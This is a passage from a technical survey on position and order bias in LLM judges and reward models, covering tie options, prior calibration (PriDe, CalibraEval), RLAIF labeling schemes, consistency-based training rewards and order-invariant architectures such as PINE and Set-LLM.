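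Allowing an undecided response distinguishes the three observers, who look the same under forced choice. Testing more stimulus levels in both orders doesn't remove the ambiguity in forced-choice data. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show that models in which observers are never undecided and models in which they guess unevenly fit such data almost equally well. In their simulations, allowing the undecided response gave more accurate estimates of the boundaries, the point of subjective equality and the difference limen from the same number of trials. The simulated observers followed the model, however, so the size of the benefit for real people is less certain.

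An undecided option makes it possible to distinguish guessing from other causes of an order effect, but not to distinguish a shift in perception from a shift in the decision criterion. For example, decision boundaries of −0.5 and 1 produce the same answers as boundaries of −0.75 and 0.75 combined with a first stimulus that seems 0.25 larger than it is. Only the model's assumption that position doesn't affect perception removes this ambiguity.

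There is also some evidence against the indecision model. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared it with an ordinary signal detection model on 19 sets of forced choices that showed a clear decision bias, and the ordinary model did better on 18. But the comparison penalizes extra parameters, and the indecision model has two more. Since forced choices contain so little information about indecision, the penalty alone could have produced this result.

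### Tie options for AI judges

A judge that is allowed to call ties may still rarely do so. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses with ties allowed and called a tie on only 3.9%. When it scored the same responses separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs received equal scores. Most of its pairwise verdicts weren't arbitrary, though, since on 3,662 pairs with equal scores but a known better response, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and its accuracy was 78.5%.

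This result complicates an argument by Yagubyan, who found that GPT-4o-mini kept picking winners in direct comparisons between two sets of responses, even though its average scores for them differed by only 0.19 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that forced choice can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into unstable verdicts. The instability supports this conclusion, but the small gap in scores doesn't, because scores given separately may be too coarse to show a real difference.

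Human raters use ties mostly when the comparison is close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between models that raters preferred about equally often, and fewer ties as the margin grew. Discarding ties therefore makes differences look larger. In the study, 90% of model pairs had a margin above 0.133 when ties were discarded, but above only 0.105 when each tie counted as half a win. Reliably detecting a margin of 0.105 would take 300 judgments, compared with 186 for 0.133.

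A tie option doesn't remove a judge's preference for a slot. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a separate parameter controls how often the judge calls a tie, and it cancels out of the odds that one response beats the other. Suppose again that A is better by 1 and the first slot adds an advantage of 1.5. The table shows the effect of making ties more likely while changing nothing else.

| Tie setting | A first: A / tie / B | B first: A / tie / B | Pairs that reverse |
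|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 54% / 42% / 4% | 16% / 57% / 27% | 15% |
| Strict | 22% / 76% / 2% | 5% / 86% / 9% | 2% |

The extra ties hide the order effect. Reversals almost disappear, but when the judge names a winner, the odds of A over B are still about 12 to 1 with A first and 0.6 to 1 with B first. Ties are also more common when B comes first, because the advantage of the first slot then works against A, the better response.

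### A stricter tie instruction

Usami and colleagues tested a stricter tie instruction on Qwen2.5-32B. In the ordinary prompt, they told the judge that the two answers might be equally good. In the strict prompt, they told it to call a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, verbosity or other surface features.

| Result | Trials | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
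| Names a winner between equal answers | 120 | 0.258 | 0 |
| Picks the better answer, gap of one element | 100 | 0.940 | 0.500 |
| Calls a tie, gap of one element | 100 | 0.060 | 0.500 |
| Picks the worse answer, gap of one element | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the better answer, gap of five elements | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The strict prompt eliminated false preferences, but the judge now called ties on half of the smallest real differences. Usami and colleagues conclude that the prompt moved the judge's criterion without changing its sensitivity.

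The results are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it. Suppose the evidence across trials is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge calls a tie unless the evidence passes a threshold in either direction. Under the ordinary prompt, the false-preference rate of 0.258 implies a threshold of 1.13. Given that threshold, the detection rate of 0.940 implies that the average evidence for a one-element gap, which is the measure of sensitivity, is 2.69.

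Under the strict prompt, the judge detected exactly half the gaps, so the average evidence equals the threshold, but we can't work out either value from this. The false-preference rate would normally locate the threshold, but a rate of zero gives only a rough lower limit. If sensitivity hadn't changed, the threshold would also be 2.69, and we would expect about one false preference in 120 trials, so seeing none isn't surprising. If sensitivity had fallen to 2.3, there would be a 7% chance of seeing none. If it had risen to 4, seeing none would be almost certain. The five-element test can't help, because the judge was right every time under both prompts. A better test would use many more pairs of equal answers and a milder instruction that leaves some false preferences.

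The strict prompt eliminated the order effect for equal answers, since all 60 pairs tied in both orders. For the one-element gap, half the trials were ties, which could mean either that half the pairs tied in both orders or that every pair tied in only one order. In the second case, order would determine whether the better answer won or tied, but a count of full reversals would still be zero.

### When ties replace real differences

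Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied the same tradeoff for another bias, a preference for responses that display citations. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, has 100 pairs in which both responses reach the same correct answer, but the one with citations omits or weakens a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators, working independently, both preferred the more complete response on 91 of the pairs.

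The judges saw each pair in both orders under increasingly strict instructions. The table shows how often they chose the more complete response.

| Judge | No warning | Ignore citation display | Correctness first | Tie if answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
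| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The last column is weak evidence of a side effect, because that instruction required a tie when only the supporting detail differed. The "correctness first" instruction provides stronger evidence, because it let the judge use the completeness of the evidence as a tiebreaker, yet three of the five judges still lost at least a fifth of their correct verdicts. GPT-5.5 lost almost none, so the size of the loss depends on the judge.

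When two responses had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on one dataset, and the strictest instruction turned all of those verdicts into ties. A higher tie rate can therefore be an improvement on equal pairs but a loss on unequal ones, so Zhao and colleagues report the two kinds of pair separately. An evaluator who warns a judge about order should also report them separately, although this experiment didn't test such a warning.

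Zhao and colleagues also recovered the lost verdicts without bringing back the citation bias. One call reduced both responses to a record of their answers, evidence and missing steps, and a second call compared the records. The judges then chose the more complete response at least 96.5% of the time, but the price was more than five times higher. Part of the judging probably happened in the first call, since it listed the missing steps. An evaluator can't remove order the way it can strip citations, because one of the two responses in a prompt has to come first.

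Here too, judges that passed a test with duplicates still showed an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek called a tie on all 1,600 comparisons of identical responses, but order affected their verdicts when only one response had citations.

### Instructions to ignore order

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation. This takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it works.

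In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracy scores, one each for the questions whose correct answer was A, B, C and D. The instruction raised this standard deviation from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points on one benchmark and from 3.3 to 3.9 on another.

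*CalibraEval* tested six pairwise judges with a longer instruction that also told them to disregard length and option labels. Averaged over three benchmarks, five judges' verdicts became less consistent across orders and labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, Qwen-14B fell from 28.7 to 15.9 and GPT-4o from 78.1 to 77.6. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved, from 23.6 to 24.4.

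These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the instruction doesn't specify which slot the judge favors or by how much, so the judge has nothing specific to correct. The results suggest the instruction usually leaves the order effect in place. If reversals fall after such an instruction, the evaluator should check whether the judge has just started calling more ties.

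Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that letting models reason at length greatly reduced it. Giving the model worked examples in which each option label was correct equally often could make the bias worse in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

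### Dividing out the judge's prior

An evaluator can estimate the judge's preference for each answer's label and slot and remove it arithmetically, instead of asking the judge to correct itself. PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' method, treats each answer's probability as proportional to the product of a prior, which reflects this preference, and the probability the judge would give based on content alone. For two responses, this is the difference model with an order term.

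With the usual example, where A is better by 1 and the first slot is worth 1.5, the method works as follows:

1. Run a small sample of pairs in both orders. For this pair, the judge answers "first" with probability 0.924 when A comes first and 0.622 when B comes first.
2. For each answer, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the two orders, convert the averages back and rescale them to sum to 1. This gives a prior of 0.818 for "first" and 0.182 for "second".
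3. Average these priors over all the pairs in the sample.
4. For every remaining pair, run only one order, divide each probability by its prior and rescale. If the judge gives 0.924 and 0.076, the division gives 1.13 and 0.42, which rescale to 0.731 and 0.269.

A judge with no order effect would also give 0.731. PriDe therefore removes the order effect from each pair if the slot advantage is constant, and it needs little more than one call per pair.

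Dividing by the prior affects the verdict only by raising the cutoff for accepting "first" from a probability of 0.5 to 0.818. This corrects the judge's criterion but adds no information about the responses, so it can't make the judge more sensitive.

*CalibraEval* drops the assumption that the two factors multiply. It learns a curve that converts each observed probability into a corrected one, and requires only that the curve never decrease. It fits the curve to make the judge's preferences agree when the responses change positions and labels. A flat curve at 0.5 would achieve perfect agreement but would be useless, so the method also rewards a large difference between the corrected probabilities before and after a swap. This reward favors extreme values, so the corrected probabilities are better for choosing a winner than for measuring how much better the winner is.

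The table gives average consistency on the same scale from 0 to 100. In the second column, the evaluator estimated the prior by replacing both responses with "N/A".

| Judge | No correction | Prior from "N/A" | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
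| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

The "N/A" prior made every judge less consistent, presumably because judges' preferences between two empty responses differ from their preferences between real ones. PriDe and CalibraEval helped some of the weaker judges but made little difference to GPT-4o. Even after the best correction, four of the six judges remained below 50, so most of their inconsistency wasn't a simple preference that one curve could remove.

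The consistency figures are somewhat biased in CalibraEval's favor, because it fitted its curve to the same test pairs and optimized agreement between their orders. Accuracy, a more independent test, rose on RewardBench from 65.3% to 67.1% for ChatGPT and from 87.2% to 88.1% for Qwen-72B. However, CalibraEval had already run every test pair in several arrangements and didn't compare its method with averaging the results. The method's practical advantage is that it can work with fewer calls. For ChatGPT, fitting the curve to 10% of the data kept more than 85% of the improvement.

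### When a prior fails on new pairs

Calibration can make the result for a new pair worse if its slot advantage differs from the sample's. Suppose A is better by 1 in log-odds, and the first slot adds 1.5 in the sample but subtracts 0.5 for this pair. With A first, the log-odds are 0.5 and the judge picks A 62% of the time. Subtracting the sample's prior of 1.5 leaves −1, so the corrected probability of A is 27% and the calibrated verdict wrongly favors the other response.

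Correcting with an estimated prior can increase bias when the task changes. In the earlier RewardBench results, Llama-3-8B favored the first slot on reasoning questions but the second on others, so a prior estimated from the reasoning questions would increase its bias on the rest. Zheng and colleagues had better results transferring priors between exam subjects, losing only a little accuracy when the subjects were very different. But those questions all had the same format, and a change such as moving from summaries to code could shift the bias more. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the material changes.

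A new prompt can have the same effect. One Llama model was biased against option C when the prompt had no worked examples but biased toward it when the prompt had five. Changes in response quality would also matter for a judge that weights the two slots unequally. For the invented Judge Y, a prior estimated from poor responses would overcorrect good ones by 0.8.

A prior can also miss a large order effect entirely. If the slot advantage is 1.5 on half the pairs and −1.5 on the other half, the average prior is 50% for each slot and PriDe changes nothing. The first-slot choice rate would also look normal, but judging each pair in both orders would reveal the reversals.

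Written reasoning causes a different problem by pushing the answer probabilities close to 0 or 1. Subtracting a correction of 1.5 from log-odds of 9.2 leaves 7.7, so the verdict stays the same. If order influenced the reasoning, calibrating the final answer does not undo that influence. The evaluator could estimate the probabilities by repeating the whole comparison, as Zheng and colleagues did when they drew 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but judging both orders would usually take fewer runs.

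PriDe has been less useful with recent models, even when the task stays the same. Yuan and Yuan estimated priors on one set of six-option multiple-choice questions and applied them to others from the same benchmark.

| Model | One order | One order with PriDe | Average over six rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0% | 63.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.8% | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 49.5% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
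| Olmo-3-7B | 39.2% | 39.1% | 45.1% |

Averaging needs six calls per question instead of one, but it improved accuracy by about 5 to 9 percentage points, while PriDe's largest gain was under 3. Some of averaging's benefit may come from combining several attempts at a hard question. Still, the difference suggests that much of the order effect in these models varied from question to question, and a single prior can't correct that variation.

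## Order effects in reward models and RLAIF

When developers train a reward model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's order effects can pass into the reward model and then into the policy, the language model they train with that reward.

Most reward models score one response at a time, so swapping two responses can't change their scores. But these models learn to score from labeled pairs, and an order effect in the labels can affect the scores they learn. The usual training method treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that people or an AI judge prefer the first response, which makes the reward model a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are computed from the text.

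Reward models that score one text at a time can still show order effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on texts that listed answer options and found that the scores depended on the position of the correct option, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. Swapping whole responses would not reveal this effect, because the options are ordered within the text.

Other reward models read two responses together and can show position bias whenever developers use them. *AesRM* (2026) tested UniRM, which compares two videos. UniRM's preference changed with the order of the videos on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

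### Three ways to label a pair

Suppose again that response A is better by 1 and that appearing first adds 1.5. A developer could label each pair once in a random order, average the probabilities from both orders into a "soft" label such as 65% for A, or keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders.

Random orders and soft labels teach the reward model the same thing on average. For one pair, the training loss is

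−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the reward model's predicted probability that A wins, and y is the label, which is 1 or 0 for a verdict and 0.651 for the soft label. The loss is linear in y, so many verdicts that average 0.651 have the same effect as the soft label. Either way, the best prediction is 0.651, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.62 instead of 1. The soft label gives a less noisy training signal, because a single verdict in a random order favors the worse response 35% of the time.

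Keeping only consistent pairs doubles the gap. The table assumes independent calls and a reward model that can fit every gap exactly.

| True gap | Learned from random orders or soft labels | Learned from consistent pairs | Pairs kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.37 | 4 | 62% |
| 3 | 2.23 | 6 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 8 | 92% |

Doubling every reward gap does little harm. Developers usually train a policy to maximize its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, so they can offset doubled rewards with a stronger penalty. Uneven shrinkage is harder to offset. Soft labels take 38% off a gap of 1 but only 21% off a gap of 4, so the reward for small improvements is too low compared with the reward for large ones.

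The filter's main drawback is that it removes close pairs. If the judge answered immediately at a temperature of 0, the filter would remove every pair with a gap below 1.5. How much this matters depends on whether small differences resemble large ones. If better responses contain more correct steps, a reward model can learn from pairs that differ by five steps and generalize to pairs that differ by one. But if a quality such as good word choice only ever makes a small difference, it will decide few of the remaining pairs. Random-order verdicts from the same judge wouldn't preserve information about that quality either, because they would split evenly on close pairs and train the reward model to score the responses equally. Soft labels would preserve it if they came from the judge's probabilities rather than its verdicts.

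*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these schemes with a judge that first writes its own grading criteria. It keeps only consistent pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labeled pairs without a separate reward model. For reinforcement learning, it compares each new response with a reference response in both orders and gives the new response half a point per win. The trained policies improved, but the improvement reflects the whole method, including the learned criteria. To isolate the effect of the labeling scheme, a developer would have to train otherwise identical policies on all three kinds of label and ask people to compare the results.

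### When one source usually comes first

Randomizing the order also breaks any link between a response's slot and its source. If a developer compares two equally good models, M and N, and always puts M's output first, a first-slot advantage of 0.5 makes M look better by 0.5, as in the earlier scaling example.

The reward model receives the text of each response but not the order in which they were shown. If M uses bulleted lists and N doesn't, bullets predict the label. The reward model then learns to score bulleted responses 0.5 higher, which turns position bias into a preference for M's style.

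A partial link has a smaller effect. If the first slot is worth 1.5 and M comes first in 70% of pairs, M wins 63% of the time, giving it a reward advantage of 0.52. The advantage is zero when M comes first in half the pairs, which labeling every pair in both orders guarantees.

Training a policy can then amplify the preference, because the policy can earn reward by adding bullets whether or not they help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same mechanism for human raters whose judgments shift with their state. A shift in preference from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. That is small for one pair, but if the shift recurs across a class of prompts, the reward model consistently favors one kind of response. Pan and colleagues add that as a policy trains, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

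Swapping the responses can no longer reveal the order effect, because the reward model scores each one alone. To find it, the developer would have to check whether the original labels favor one slot, or test the reward model on the same content written in both styles.

### Position bias in early RLAIF

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, measured position bias in its labelers, three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model that compared summaries of Reddit posts.

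| Labeler | Chose the same slot in both orders | Slot favored in those cases | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, 94% of the time | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, 91% of the time | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time | 62.7% |

Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders into soft labels and trained a reward model on them. *HRLAIF* (2024), a later RLAIF method, also includes a step to counter position bias in its labels.

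Even the most biased labeler, XS, produced a useful policy. Human evaluators preferred that policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeler's feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both policies were trained on averaged labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the averaging helped.

A more accurate reward model also doesn't always produce a better policy. When Lee and colleagues used a simpler labeling prompt, their reward model agreed with people on 77.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for their usual prompt, but the policy trained with it did worse.

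Lee and colleagues also had the XS model rate responses one at a time during training, from 1 to 10, and used the rating as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on the XS model's pairwise labels 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because the policy received the XS model's ratings directly and there was no separate reward model to become outdated as the policy changed. Avoiding position bias may also have contributed.

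### Swapped copies of training pairs

Developers can also train the judge to be less sensitive to order. The simplest method is to add a copy of each training pair with the responses swapped and the label flipped to match. A judge that always picks the response in the same position is then right on one version of each pair and wrong on the other, so training does not reward it for favoring that position.

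Showing each pair once in a random order removes the incentive on average, but a slot preference can still appear during training. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, examined a small evaluator that was trained on randomly ordered pairs and compares two replies using a language model's internal activations. After the second pass through the data, it chose whichever reply came first, in both orders, on 75.8% of test pairs.

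An earlier version of the paper missed this because it always measured accuracy with the preferred reply first. Accuracy was 94.9% in that order but 19.2% when Kirin swapped the replies. Averaging the scores from both orders gave 64.7% accuracy. The earlier version did include a swap test, and it treated the correlation of −0.94 between the scores for the two orders as a good sign. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the test couldn't detect a slot preference, which adds such a constant.

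The order effect had vanished by the fourth pass, while accuracy averaged over both orders stayed between 63.7% and 65.3%. Removing the effect therefore made the evaluator more consistent but barely more accurate.

A balanced choice rate alone does not show that training has worked. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a pairwise reward model that at first favored the second response. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model chose the first response moved toward 50%, but it kept varying between batches until the developers added a weighting for position bias.

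### Rewards for consistent verdicts

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a judge for consistency. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 22,000 synthetic pairs in which they had deliberately made one response worse or knew its answer was wrong. The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. In the basic version, it earns 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. With the consistency reward, it earns the point only if its verdict is correct in both orders.

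The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness (12,700 pairs) and JudgeBench (350 pairs). Accuracy is the average over the two orders.

| Training | PPE: accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: reversals | JudgeBench: accuracy | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
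| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 53.9% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On the larger benchmark, swapped copies had almost no effect. The consistency reward reduced reversals by 8.1 percentage points but didn't raise accuracy. Of that reduction, a net 4.8 points went to pairs that the judge got right in both orders, and about 3.3 went to pairs that it got wrong in both. The JudgeBench results look better, but that benchmark has 350 pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

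Greater consistency can still give a developer who discards reversed pairs more labels of the same quality. On PPE, the consistency reward increased the share of pairs kept from about 63% to 71%, and roughly 62% of the kept labels were correct in both cases.

Neither remedy removed the judge's preference for one slot. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on both orders was 12 points more accurate in the original order than in the swapped one. With the consistency reward, it was 12 points more accurate in the swapped order.

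### Agreement and correctness as separate rewards

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reward agreement separately from correctness. Each verdict earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus another +1 if it matches the verdict from the other order and −1 if it doesn't. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, the average rewards are:

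| Verdicts in the two orders | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Both right | 2 |
| Both wrong | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | −1 |

A judge therefore earns more for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. A judge that can't tell which response is better gains by following any feature of the text, such as length, because that makes its verdicts agree across the two orders. J1 gives no reward for being wrong in both orders or for being right in only one.

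The method also changes how the judge learns from its rewards. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a judge always picks the first response. Its samples are all right when the better response comes first and all wrong when it comes second. The rewards within each prompt are therefore equal, and the judge learns nothing from the pair under ordinary GRPO. Zheng and colleagues instead compare each sample with the average over both orders, which puts the right answers above average and the wrong ones below. The judge then learns to answer "first" more often when the better response comes first and less often when it comes second.

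They tested both changes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | MT-Bench: accuracy | MT-Bench: consistency | PreferenceBench: accuracy | PreferenceBench: consistency | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 25.2% | 60.8% | 22.6% | 60.5% | 31.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 85.1% | 70.9% | 76.9% |
| With agreement reward | 75.2% | 83.1% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 70.6% | 79.0% |
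| With shared average | 76.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.7% |
| With both | 77.6% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 87.2% | 71.0% | 82.7% |

Most of the improvement in consistency came from ordinary training on correct verdicts. The agreement reward alone raised consistency a little further on all three benchmarks but left accuracy about the same, as in J1. The two changes together raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on two benchmarks and hardly at all on RewardBench.

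A larger reported gain on JudgeBench, from 48.2% to 57.1%, is doubtful. The judge was right in both orders on 32.4% of pairs and inconsistent on 41.7%. It can be right at most half the time on inconsistent pairs, so its accuracy should be no higher than 53.3%, unless the figures cover different sets of answers.

The judge also learned consistency mainly for the swap it had trained on, which changes both the order and the labels of the responses. On PreferenceBench, its consistency was 87.2% for that swap, but 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. A developer who later rewrites the prompt could therefore bring back part of the order effect.

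### Scoring each response separately

A judge that scores each response in a separate call can't favor a response for its position. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs as their other judges. It scores each response from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better response gets the higher score. Its preference doesn't reverse when the order is swapped, but it can give both responses the same score.

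Whitehouse and colleagues count both reversals and ties as failures, which makes separate scoring look much better. On PPE, the 8-billion-parameter version was right on 53.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge trained on both orders was right in both on 39.1%. But a pairwise judge that reverses is still right in one of the two orders. Giving ties half a point makes the comparison fairer:

| Judge | PPE: pairwise | PPE: separate scores | JudgeBench: pairwise | JudgeBench: separate scores |
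|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 72.6% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

The main advantage of separate scoring is therefore consistency. It doesn't clearly reduce accuracy, which is surprising because a pairwise judge can check one response against the other.

Kirin tested more directly whether reading replies together helps. One small network scored each reply separately. Another read both replies together, ran once in each order, and used half the difference between the two outputs, so swapping the replies always reversed the sign of the result. The first network picked the preferred reply on 64.9% of pairs and the second on 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.0 to 1.4 points, so reading the replies together may not help. The test covered one family of models and one dataset, so it provides little evidence about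 large judges that reason in writing.

### Models that process candidates without order

Some designs let a model read both responses in one prompt but make its output independent of their order. Wang and colleagues developed one called PINE, which needs no further training. It changes every attention layer as follows:

1. Tokens in each response can attend to the whole of the other response, not only to text that came earlier in the prompt. Within a response, attention still runs from later tokens to earlier ones.
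2. The model measures how strongly each part of the text attends to each response, ignoring position.
3. It assigns new positions from these measurements, with the more relevant response closer. When a response's own tokens are attending, that response always counts as the last one.

The model's output doesn't depend on the original order. The first layer's input doesn't depend on that order, so neither does its output, and the same follows for each later layer.

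Wang and colleagues report that PINE raises accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions, usually relative to a run with the answers in random order. But some of those random-order runs scored lower than the same model did in either fixed order. Random placement alone is unlikely to cause this, so the average of the two fixed orders is a safer baseline.

| Judge | Reasoning: random order | Reasoning: average of fixed orders | Reasoning: PINE | All questions: average of fixed orders | All questions: PINE |
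|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.3% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9% | 84.1% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 68.2% | 75.9% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 78.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 91.3% | 83.9% | 84.5% |

Against this baseline, PINE still improves three of the five judges on reasoning, but its effect over all questions is small, and it makes Qwen1.5-72B worse. It also takes about twice as long as an ordinary run, which is roughly as long as judging both orders.

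Newer models may be harder to adapt. Yuan and Yuan tested a variant of PINE on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 39.2% to 35.8% for Olmo-3-7B. They couldn't apply it to four other models, which combine attention with other kinds of layer. Their variant also no longer guaranteed order invariance when the options had letters, because moving an option changed its letter.

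In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) change the model and then retrain it. They first remove the usual position numbers and let tokens in the prompt attend to later text as well as earlier text. This removes all information about order, including word order, so they restore word order within each candidate by numbering every candidate's tokens from the same starting point. They also block attention between candidates. Otherwise, the model could confuse "Paris is great, London is awful" with "Paris is awful, London is great", because "great" and "awful" would have the same position number and the model couldn't match either word to its city.

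Blocking attention between responses harmed the untrained judges in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but Set-LLM did well with retraining. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, an ordinary retrained Gemma 2B model averaged 56.3% accuracy over all orders of the options and answered 26.9% of questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 65.0% on both measures. A majority vote of the ordinary model's answers across all orders scored about 60%. Across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases and the majority vote in 16.

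These are gains in accuracy as well as consistency, but Egressy and Stühmer tested only multiple-choice questions. Long responses may need closer comparison, but Set-LLM can relate candidates only indirectly, through other parts of the prompt such as the question, until it begins its answer. The guarantee also requires more precise arithmetic than language models normally use, because adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the rounded sum.
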